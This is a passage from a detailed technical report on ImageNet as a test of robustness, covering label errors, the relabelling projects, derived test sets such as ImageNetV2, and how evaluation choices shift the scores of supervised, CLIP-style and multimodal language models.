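# ImageNet as a test of robustness: distribution shift, spurious correlations and the limits of benchmark accuracy

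## What ImageNet is and why robustness researchers use it

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories of objects, animals and scenes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it in 2006, and her group at Princeton presented it in 2009. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 classes called ImageNet-1k. A model has to name the class each photograph shows, and since 2012 the share it gets right has been the usual measure of progress in image recognition.

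Researchers also use ImageNet to study robustness, the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy when the pictures change in ways that give people little trouble. Models that name nine in ten of its photographs correctly can do far worse on pictures such as a drawing of a banana or a chair lying on its side. To find out which changes lower accuracy, researchers have made many more test sets from ImageNet's images and classes.

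### Building ImageNet-1k

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the classes. They started from WordNet, a kind of dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree, with "whippet" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". They chose 1,000 sets, none of which is an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot be a class if "whippet" is one. In 2012 they replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

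For each class they sent the synonyms to image search engines, in several languages, and gathered the results as candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of candidates next to the definition of the class and marked every image that contained it. Several workers judged each image, and it entered the dataset only if a convincing majority had marked it. How large a majority depended on the class, since laypeople agree more readily about a cat than about a Burmese cat. (The share of workers who pick an image, its selection frequency, later turned out to affect how hard a test set is.)

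The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one class at a time and were never asked which of the 1,000 classes fitted an image best, so the label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph. One validation image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a hooded sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They rechecked the validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

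ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. During the yearly competition that ran from 2010 to 2017, the organisers kept the test labels private and used them to score entries. Anyone can download the validation labels, and papers today almost always report accuracy on those 50,000 images, which is what "ImageNet accuracy" means from here on. Researchers have therefore been using the same photographs to choose between models for more than a decade.

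### Accuracy and the record

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-ranked class is the labelled one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. If a model ranks "computer keyboard" first and "computer mouse" second for the photograph above, its answer is wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5. The competition used top-5 so that a model would not lose points for naming an unlabelled object that is in the image. Error is 100% minus accuracy.

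The winning top-5 error fell quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives 28.2% for 2010 and 16.4% for AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win turned the field towards deep learning. The error fell to 6.7% with GoogLeNet in 2014, 3.57% with ResNet in 2015 and 2.25% with SENet in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest. Attention moved to top-1 accuracy, on which AlexNet had scored about 60%. *CoCa* (2022) reported 91.0%, and its model still ranks first on OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a leaderboard that collects figures from papers and may well have missed some. The leaderboard also lists a model from March 2020 at 90.2%. If the leaderboard is roughly right, the record has risen by less than a point in six years, and ImageNet accuracy alone does little to separate the best models.

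### The claim of human-level performance

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their network had outperformed humans on ImageNet, with a top-5 error of 4.94% against 5.1% for humans.

The human figure came from Russakovsky and colleagues and was essentially one person's score. This annotator practised on several hundred images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with the 1,000 classes and example pictures of each on the screen. A second annotator, who had practised less, labelled 258 images and got 12.0% of them wrong. On 1,500 images, an error rate of 5.1% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of 0.16 points could easily be due to chance. One diligent annotator also may not represent people in general. Later networks widened the lead, and SENet's error rate of 2.25% is slightly below even the 2.4% that Russakovsky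 and colleagues gave as an optimistic estimate for humans.

The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. People mostly went wrong because they could not tell similar breeds and species apart, or because they forgot that a class was on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues compared them with a network, GoogLeNet, which had trouble with small or thin objects, colour-filtered photographs, drawings, toys, statues and unusual viewpoints. People found most of these easy. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. "Superhuman" was therefore true in a narrow sense, because the test heavily rewards knowledge of dog breeds and contains few of the pictures on which people do better. Several later test sets consist of such pictures.

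### Three kinds of model

A supervised model trains on images with class labels, which in this report are usually ImageNet's. Its last layer produces one number for each of the 1,000 classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest number. It can only predict one of these classes, even when the photograph shows something else.

CLIP-style models, named after the model OpenAI published in 2021, are trained on images from the web and their captions. One half of the model turns images into vectors (lists of numbers) and the other half does the same with text. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, researchers run ImageNet's 1,000 class names through the text half, often inside phrases like "a photo of a whippet", and pick the class whose vector is closest to the image's. They call this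 zero-shot classification because it works without further training on labelled examples of the classes. Researchers can also train the model further on such examples, which is called fine-tuning. *CoCa*, which combines this method with training to write captions, reached 86.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and 91.0% after fine-tuning.

A multimodal language model takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text. Somebody then has to turn the reply into one of the 1,000 classes, and the score depends a good deal on how they do it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the usual ways:

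- In the multiple-choice version the model picks from a few class names, typically four. This inflates scores, because most of the classes that the model might have confused with the right one are missing from the options.
- In the closed-world version the prompt lists all 1,000 names. Models sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list: GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. The evaluator can count these replies as wrong or match each to the nearest listed name.
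- In the open-world version the model names what it sees without any list, and a text encoder (a program that turns text into vectors) finds the closest class name.

On the same photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it was given the full list of class names and off-list replies counted as wrong, 52.7% when the evaluators matched those replies to the nearest name on the list, and 62.0% when it was given no list. An accuracy figure for a multimodal language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

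Kisel and colleagues found accuracies of 90.1% for the strongest supervised model, 84.1% for the strongest CLIP-style model and 76.4% for GPT-4o, using the original labels and the best method for each model. These figures cover 625 of the classes and leave out most of the wildlife that only experts can tell apart. Wrong labels account for part of the gap. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024, and the group did not test GPT-5 because of technical problems with access, so the ranking is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

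### Distribution shift and the interest from AI safety

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is given later. For example, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. *TRACER* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning, reports a CLIP model's results on both datasets. Zero-shot, the model correctly classified 68.3% of ImageNet's validation images and 48.3% of the sketches. Fine-tuning on ImageNet by one of the standard methods raised its accuracy by about 14 points on the validation images, to 82.4%, but by only 2 points on the sketches, to 50.3%. The task is the same on both datasets, since a sketch of a whippet still shows a whippet, but the sketches lack colour and most of the texture and background found in photographs.

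In this example, 82.4% is the in-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on data like the reference test set, and 50.3% is the out-of-distribution accuracy. The sketches are a natural shift because they are different images that somebody collected. Blurring the validation photographs by computer would create a synthetic shift.

Statisticians had studied such differences long before anyone connected them with AI safety. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, included robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. The paper warned that systems make more errors in unfamiliar conditions and that these errors can go unnoticed. For example, speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones, and are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.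 A system that acts on its own predictions can therefore do damage before anybody notices that conditions differ from those in its training data.

ImageNet was convenient for studying robustness. The task is fixed and easy for most people to understand. Research groups had already published the weights of many trained models, so researchers could evaluate dozens or hundreds of them on a new test set without training any themselves. Running most of these models on 50,000 images takes little compute. The models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so researchers can study which of these correlates with robustness. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, led the work on four of the best-known test sets (ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R) while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley.

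ImageNet is convenient for robustness research, but whether a robustness score on photographs measures anything about safety is still in dispute. Researchers continue to use it anyway. *TRACER*, from May 2026, reports results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, all of which date from 2019 or 2020.

### The main derived test sets

A derived test set reuses ImageNet's images or its classes. Volkov and colleagues sort the sets this way, and the difference affects how far one can trust a score. ImageNet-C consists of altered validation images, so every wrong label in the original is wrong there too. Sets such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R apply ImageNet's classes to new images, so they inherit the flaws in the classes, such as pairs with overlapping definitions. ImageNet-O is a special case because its images show objects from outside the 1,000 classes.

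| Test set | Year | What is changed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | Validation images with 15 kinds of computer-made corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at 5 strengths | 75 versions of the 50,000 images |
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 3 sets of 10,000 images |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Black-and-white sketches in place of photographs | About 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
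| ObjectNet | 2019 | New photographs of household objects in varied rotations, rooms and viewpoints | 50,000 images, 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Unaltered photographs that a standard model misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-O | 2019 | Photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes that a standard model confidently placed in one of them | 2,000 images |
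| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-9 | 2020 | Objects and backgrounds separated and recombined | About 4,000 images per variant, 9 broad classes |
| CounterAnimal | 2024 | Photographs of animals, grouped by common and uncommon background | About 13,000 images, 45 classes |

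## Wrong and missing labels in the validation set

ImageNet accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first answer matches the one recorded label, so a correct answer counts as a miss when the label is wrong. One percentage point is 500 images. EVA-02, the strongest supervised model in the comparisons below, misses about 4,600 images. The most recent relabelling rejects about 6,000 of the original labels, so it is no longer obvious whether a miss by a top-ranked model is due to a wrong answer or a wrong label.

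### Four faults

One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Other errors are much harder to see. Volkov and colleagues found that a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Some images show objects from several ImageNet classes but have only one label. For example, a photograph labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, but only "hammer" counts as correct.

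ImageNet has a class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered wild species, but nearly all the photographs in it show pet ferrets, which have no class of their own. Kisel and colleagues therefore renamed the class "domestic ferret". The number of wrong labels thus depends partly on how one interprets the classes.

Some ImageNet classes have overlapping definitions. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, so a model shown a pair of sunglasses can only guess which label the image has. In other pairs, one class contains the other, as "tub" contains "bathtub". *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which reviewed the 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists, found that 11.9% overlap with another class and a further 11.5% have no clear definition.

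### How the relabelling projects worked

Annotators can't keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so the projects gave them a few candidates per image to judge, mostly classes that existing models had predicted. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators reviewed 10,000 validation images this way and picked one label for each distinct object.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, covered all 50,000 validation images. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 images, which the team used to choose six of 19 models to propose labels. They searched for the group that made the fewest useless suggestions while still proposing at least 97% of the labels the experts accepted. Where all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it, so a wrong label that every model reproduced would have survived this step. For each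 of the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers marked each candidate class as present, absent or uncertain. A statistical model weighted the workers by their estimated error rates. For animals, it also counted the original label as a sixth vote, since laypeople often cannot tell species apart. The resulting set, ReaL (Reassessed Labels), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163.

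In the same year, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues relied on experts instead. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), their panel of three reviewed every distinct prediction that 70 models made on 20,000 validation images.

Vasudevan and colleagues used the resulting labels to study what a strong supervised model, ViT-3B, still got wrong. Five reviewers examined all 676 of its apparent mistakes and decided that 298, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or arguable or the label was bad. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same car model. A label set built from older models' predictions goes out of date because a new model can give correct answers that nobody has reviewed.

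*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) took a cheaper route. An algorithm flagged images whose label a trained model rejected, and people checked only those. This gives a lower bound, which Vasudevan and colleagues report as 5.83% for ImageNet. (Kisel and colleagues credit the same study with about 20%, which its data do not bear out.)

These projects mostly kept the existing class definitions. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), by a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, treated the definitions as part of the problem. An expert rechecked four classes from the weasel family and found that more than half of the photographs in the class "weasel" had the wrong label.

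The same group, Volkov and colleagues, then relabelled the whole validation set from scratch and published the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. The seven annotators were trained in-house, and none was a specialist in the fine-grained classes. They worked through the classes in 97 groups of related classes. For each class, they looked at the photographs before writing a definition based on what they saw, and they renamed the class if the old name was misleading. They then drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that stood out on first viewing. At first they had boxed everything visible, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked.

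The annotators here also used models: a detector to suggest bounding boxes, and a CLIP-style model to list the 20 most likely classes with example pictures. In a second phase, still unfinished, the annotators are rechecking the images using the final guidelines and suggestions from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues expect this phase to make only minor changes.

ReImageNet finds several valid classes in 33.3% of images and none in 3.8%. It rejects roughly 12% of the original labels, which includes the 3.8% of images with no valid class and another 8.3% that show some ImageNet class but not the labeled one. The table compares the projects using counts from Volkov and colleagues. A label also counts as rejected if a project accepted no class for the image. By these counts, the study that checked only flagged images rejects 4.6% of labels rather than 5.83%. The higher figure probably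 includes flagged images whose original label was one of several valid ones.

| Project | Images checked | Original label rejected | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.3% |
| *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* | 5,440 flagged images | 4.6% of all 50,000 | 11.0% of those flagged |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% |
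| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 18.0% | 21.6% |

The estimates vary widely, and only partly because the projects checked different images. Guo (2026) compared ReaL and ReImageNet image by image in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. By Guo's slightly different count, ReaL rejects 15.7% of labels and ReImageNet 11.1%. Together, these figures imply that both reject the same label on only about 6% of images, or roughly 3,000. Those labels are probably wrong, but the several thousand that only one project rejects are debatable. Many of these disagreements may come from how classes are defined or from species that neither group of annotators could identify.

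### Multi-label accuracy

With several labels per image, accuracy needs a new definition. Volkov and colleagues use this one:

accuracy = (1/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)

Here n is the number of images with at least one valid class. For image i, αᵢ is 1 if the model's top prediction is in the set Lᵢ* and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ* contains every class the annotators found in the image, plus any class equivalent to one of them, so "laptop" counts wherever "notebook computer" does.

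For the photograph labelled "computer mouse" from the previous section, ReImageNet lists eight classes: computer mouse, space bar, desk, sweatshirt, computer keyboard, cellular telephone, T-shirt and window shade. If a model predicts "desk", it scores 0 under the original label, but α is 1 under the new ones. If it predicts "monitor", it scores 0 under both.

Other papers calculate multi-label accuracy slightly differently. Shankar and colleagues recommended computing accuracy for each class separately and then averaging over classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) does this too, but also accepts answers that the reviewers marked as unclear. When an image has no valid class, Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct, while Volkov and colleagues exclude the image. All of these methods are more lenient than top-1 accuracy, so a multi-label score of 91%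 is not comparable with a top-1 score of 91% from an older leaderboard.

### How the scores move

The figures below are from Volkov and colleagues and cover the 48,114 images with a valid class.

| Model | Kind | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
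| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | CLIP-style | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7, so wrong and missing labels explain just over a quarter of the language model's deficit.

### Why the strongest supervised models gain least

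Volkov and colleagues take these figures to show that models which rely less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. The usual explanation is that supervised models have learned the quirks of the labels. ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same procedure, so systematic errors in one set often appear in the other, and a model that has learned these errors scores higher by repeating them.

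Another possible explanation is that EVA-02 had little room to improve, because it had few images marked wrong under the old labels. In Kisel and colleagues' results on an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, EVA-02 was right on 90.1% of images by the old labels, on 90.0% by the new ones, and on 84.4% by both. It gained 5.7 points from images that were right only by the new labels and lost 5.8 from those that were right only by the old ones. GPT-4o gained 9.6 and lost 3.6. Limited room to improve could explain why EVA-02 gained less than GPT-4o, but not why it lost more.

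The models lose accuracy on images where they gave the original label but the annotators had rejected it. The annotators replaced the label with another class on 9.5% of images. On these, the figures imply that EVA-02 repeated the rejected label about 61% of the time, SigLIP 2 about 48% and GPT-4o about 38%. Many rejected labels are plausible, so even models that never trained on ImageNet's labels often choose them. EVA-02's rate is 13 points higher than SigLIP 2's, which is roughly what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of the errors.

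Beyer and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing real models with an imaginary one that recognises everything in an image and names one of the valid classes at random. On images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, the imaginary model would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. They concluded that such models exploit bias in the labelling. That conclusion seems premature, because a person who named the most prominent object might also beat a random choice.

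There are other objections to the "quirks" reading:

- The new labels may be wrong. Kisel and colleagues sent the images with rejected labels back to annotators, along with anonymised suggestions. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the first correction and the image had a single label, the annotators threw the correction out entirely in about half of cases. Some of EVA-02's "repeated errors" were presumably right answers.
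- The suggestions may have nudged annotators towards the classes that CLIP-style and language models prefer. This cannot be the whole story, since GPT-5.4 also gains more than EVA-02 on all four earlier label sets that Volkov and colleagues tried. With ReaL, which predates these models, the gains are 6.2 points and 0.7. (These two figures also include the effect of dropping images without a label.)
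- Some of what supervised models learn is convention rather than error. The class "ear" nominally means a spike of grain, but most of its photographs show corn. A supervised model has seen hundreds of them, while a language model has only the name to go on.

Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also occur in the training set, each under a different label there. Memorizing these photographs is therefore not a good explanation for a model's agreement with the validation labels.

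Learned quirks probably explain part of the pattern, but how much is unclear. The size of EVA-02's gain also depends heavily on who made the labels. It gains 5.7 points with the labels of Shankar and colleagues but loses 6.1 with those of *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. Many of that paper's corrections look doubtful. Where it replaced the original label with a single different one, EVA-02 agrees with the new label 16% of the time and with ReImageNet 77% of the time.

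### How prompts change the scores of language models

Better labels changed GPT-5.4's score by five points, but the wording and format of the question can matter more for this kind of model. Kisel and colleagues tested several such choices on samples of the validation set, scored here with the original labels.

GPT-4o scored 99.6% on four-option multiple-choice questions when the three wrong options were random classes, and 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. It scored 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes.

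Sending several images in one request is cheaper but can distort the results. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy dropped from 42.6% with one image per request to 27.2% with ten, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The order of the images also affects accuracy. When all ten images came from the same class, GPT-4o rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give every image in a batch the same label. An evaluator who works through the validation set class by class would therefore inflate the models' accuracy without noticing.

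GPT-4o scored 4 points lower when asked for a class number instead of a name, and LLaVA-OneVision's score fell by 35 points, to 7.7%. A score that low is very weak evidence about what the model can see.

GPT-5.4's 77.6% also comes from the open-world format, which Volkov and colleagues used for all the language models and which gives no list of classes. On the 625 classes, GPT-4o scored 5.5 points lower in this format than when it was given the full list and replies outside it were matched to the nearest name. If GPT-5.4 behaves similarly, it trails EVA-02 by less than the table shows, but nobody has published that comparison.

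### What a difference of one point can still show

With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.13 percentage points, so a one-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the lead reflects better recognition or just closer agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones.

A small lead shows little when the models were trained in different ways. EfficientNetV2 is 0.3 points ahead of SigLIP 2 on the original labels but 0.8 points behind on ReImageNet. The lead can vanish even between similar models. Noisy Student beat BiT-L, another supervised model of the time, by 0.8 points on ImageNet, but the two tied on ReaL at 90.5%. Beyer and colleagues found that an extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with only about half a point of ReaL accuracy in the stronger half of their models, compared with 0.86 points in the weaker half.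 Guo's data suggest a reason, since 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers miss have a wrong label.

Still, some leads on the original labels hold up when people review the mistakes by hand. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for ViT-3B, which scored 89.5% on the original labels, and Greedy Soups, which scored 90.9%. ViT-3B made 378 real mistakes on the 20,000 images and Greedy Soups made 249, about a third fewer. On the 1,000 of these images that people had also labelled, both ViT-3B (97.8%) and Greedy Soups (98.6%) beat the best human labeller (97.4%) overall. On objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms, the human was ahead of Greedy Soups by an image or two (99.0% against 98.8%).

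The reviewers also marked which mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the classes, such as ViT-3B's answer of "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups' were of this kind, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers used these obvious mistakes to build ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images that at least three of four strong models got badly wrong. Most older models, from AlexNet to the ResNets, get 10 to 25 of them right. *CoCa*'s fine-tuned model, which was not used to choose the images, gets 42 right.

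## Rebuilding the test set: ImageNetV2

Even with perfect labels, ImageNet accuracy could be a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs. Since 2012 researchers have compared models on the same 50,000 images and kept the designs that scored best, so part of the progress might be specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new photographs with the original procedure and running existing models on them. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. Much of that drop probably comes from the way they chose the new images, and the cause of the rest is still unclear.

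### Collecting the new images

The group, based at Berkeley, replicated the validation set rather than the training set. The validation set is easier to replicate because nearly all its images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class, but only for photographs from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the final release of ImageNet-1k. They avoided earlier photographs because ImageNet's organisers might already have used up the good ones, and near-duplicates of ImageNet images would have been hard to spot. For classes with too few usable photographs, the group extended the search to 2014.

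They sorted the Flickr results by upload date rather than relevance, because the relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and therefore favour photographs that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

As in the original procedure, workers on Mechanical Turk then ticked the photographs that showed a given class, in grids of 48 images. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency, so an image ticked by seven out of ten workers scores 0.7. Every grid also contained at least six original validation images, three of them from the given class, so the group could estimate selection frequencies for the old images with the same workers. They needed these estimates because ImageNet's publications do not give the level of agreement that each class required.

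From the candidates, the group built three test sets of 10,000 images, with ten images per class:

- For MatchedFrequency, they sorted the original images of each class into five bins by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin.
- For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
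- For TopImages, they took the ten images with the highest selection frequency.

MatchedFrequency is the closest copy of the original, and papers that mention ImageNetV2 without further detail usually mean this version.

Before testing any models, the group looked through every image and replaced those that were mislabelled, duplicated or untypical of the original set. At one point, about half of the photographs for "great white shark" showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in the original, so the group replaced some of them with photographs of live sharks. The review took 33 rounds and raised the accuracy of a ResNet on MatchedFrequency by about 4 points, so it can't have caused the drop.

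### The size of the drop

All 67 models did worse on the new images, including some from before deep learning. Four of the neural networks show the pattern:

| Model | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 competition had reached 89% on the original task, so Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

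The ranking of the models hardly changed. Among the neural networks, a straight line predicts the new top-1 accuracy well from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured value is 67.0%. For AlexNet it gives 42.5% against a measured 44.0%, a looser fit, but AlexNet is far less accurate than most of the other models. (Why the relation is so close to a line is a separate question, which later work on many other test sets took up.)

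### Did researchers overfit to the validation set?

A model overfits when it does well on particular images without getting better at the task. This usually happens with training images, but it can also happen with a test set that researchers reuse, even if no model trains on it. When researchers try many designs and keep whichever scores highest, some of the winners will have been lucky on those test images. Recht and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting.

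To separate it from other causes, they split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution behind it, meaning all the images that the original procedure could have produced. S′ and D′ are the same things for the new test set, and A is a model's accuracy. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reuse of the test set has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, which exists if the new procedure yields systematically harder images than the old one. The third is the generalization gap, which contains only sampling error because nobody had used the new images to develop a model. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin for that error is at most 1 point, so chance can explain very little of an 11-point drop.

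One model's results can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so the group compared models of different ages. Later models should have a larger adaptivity gap because they come from more rounds of tuning on the same images. Suppose a newer model beats an older one by 10 points on the validation set, and 3 of those points come from tuning to those images. On new images of equal difficulty, it would lead by only 7 points, and the slope of the line would be 0.7.

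The measured slope is 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19. ResNet-152 beats AlexNet by 21.8 points on the old images and by 23.0 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap is the main cause of the drop and that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely one.

They offered two possible reasons why a decade of reusing the test set did so little harm, without much evidence for either. Researchers mostly react to a test score when it beats the previous best, which limits how much they can learn about individual images. They also train nearly all the models with similar algorithms on the same data, so the models are similar and few may score well on the test set by chance.

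Recht and colleagues point out a gap in the argument from the slope. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would be lower but no flatter. In one experiment that bears on this, they held out 50,000 training images, replaced them with the validation images, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, repeating this five times with different held-out images. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.5% and 92.7% each time, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If the design of ResNet-50 had been tuned to quirks of the validation images, the model should have done worse on the held-out ones. This is fairly good evidence against a uniform inflation, although researchers also tune their designs to do well on the training images.

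Another weakness is that a harder test set can by itself produce a slope above 1. A perfect model would score 100% on both sets, so the gap must eventually close as models improve. This effect could hide a small amount of overfitting, but it could hardly hide severe overfitting, in which scores keep rising on the old images and stall on new ones.

### Selection frequency and difficulty

The other two test sets show how much the choice of images matters. All three consist of Flickr photographs from the same candidate pool, and the group checked the labels in each.

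| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over the models, in percentage points, relative to the original validation set. Top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy.

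Recht and colleagues took this as a sign of brittleness. The models had "superhuman" scores on the original images but lost accuracy on slightly harder photographs that most workers had matched to the right class. The researchers did not measure human accuracy on the new ImageNet images, but they did so for CIFAR-10, a smaller, ten-class dataset that they had replicated in the same way. Among the images that were hardest for the models, people did about equally well on the old and new ones.

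The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, lower than any of the three new sets. Yet the models were less accurate on MatchedFrequency and Threshold0.7 than on the original images. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, MatchedFrequency should have been about as easy as the original set, and Threshold0.7 clearly easier.

### How noisy votes made the new images harder

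Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in the workers' votes could explain the drop in accuracy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would pick an image, so two sets of images matched on that estimate can still differ in how often people would actually pick them.

They illustrate this with coins. Suppose pile A contains trick coins that always land heads and pile B contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the coins in pile B that match those in pile A, which means ten heads in a row. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of this, so a pile of 10,000 would contain about ten matches. The original ten flips cannot be used to tell these coins from the trick coins, because the coins were chosen for landing heads on those flips. But they are still fair, and each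 will land heads about five times in the next ten flips.

Many of Flickr's search results show the class badly or not at all, so a candidate that gets seven votes out of ten has a good chance of being a weak image that was scored too high. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of voting years earlier, so an original image with seven votes is more likely to be a good one that was scored too low. A set of candidates matched to the original images on these votes will therefore be worse than the originals, even though the errors in the votes average out to zero.

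Engstrom and colleagues also calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model. An image's true selection frequency, s, is the share of all possible workers who would pick it, and n is the number of workers who judge it. The model uses Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1; Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β). In the model, s follows Beta(α, β) among the Flickr candidates and Beta(α + 1, β) among ImageNet's images. The second distribution would result if the organisers had accepted each candidate with probability s.

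The replicators see only the votes. They accept a candidate with a probability proportional to how common its observed frequency is among ImageNet's images, divided by how common it is among the candidates. With error-free votes, this rule would reproduce ImageNet's distribution exactly. With n votes per image, the result is a mixture:

new test set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the candidates' distribution

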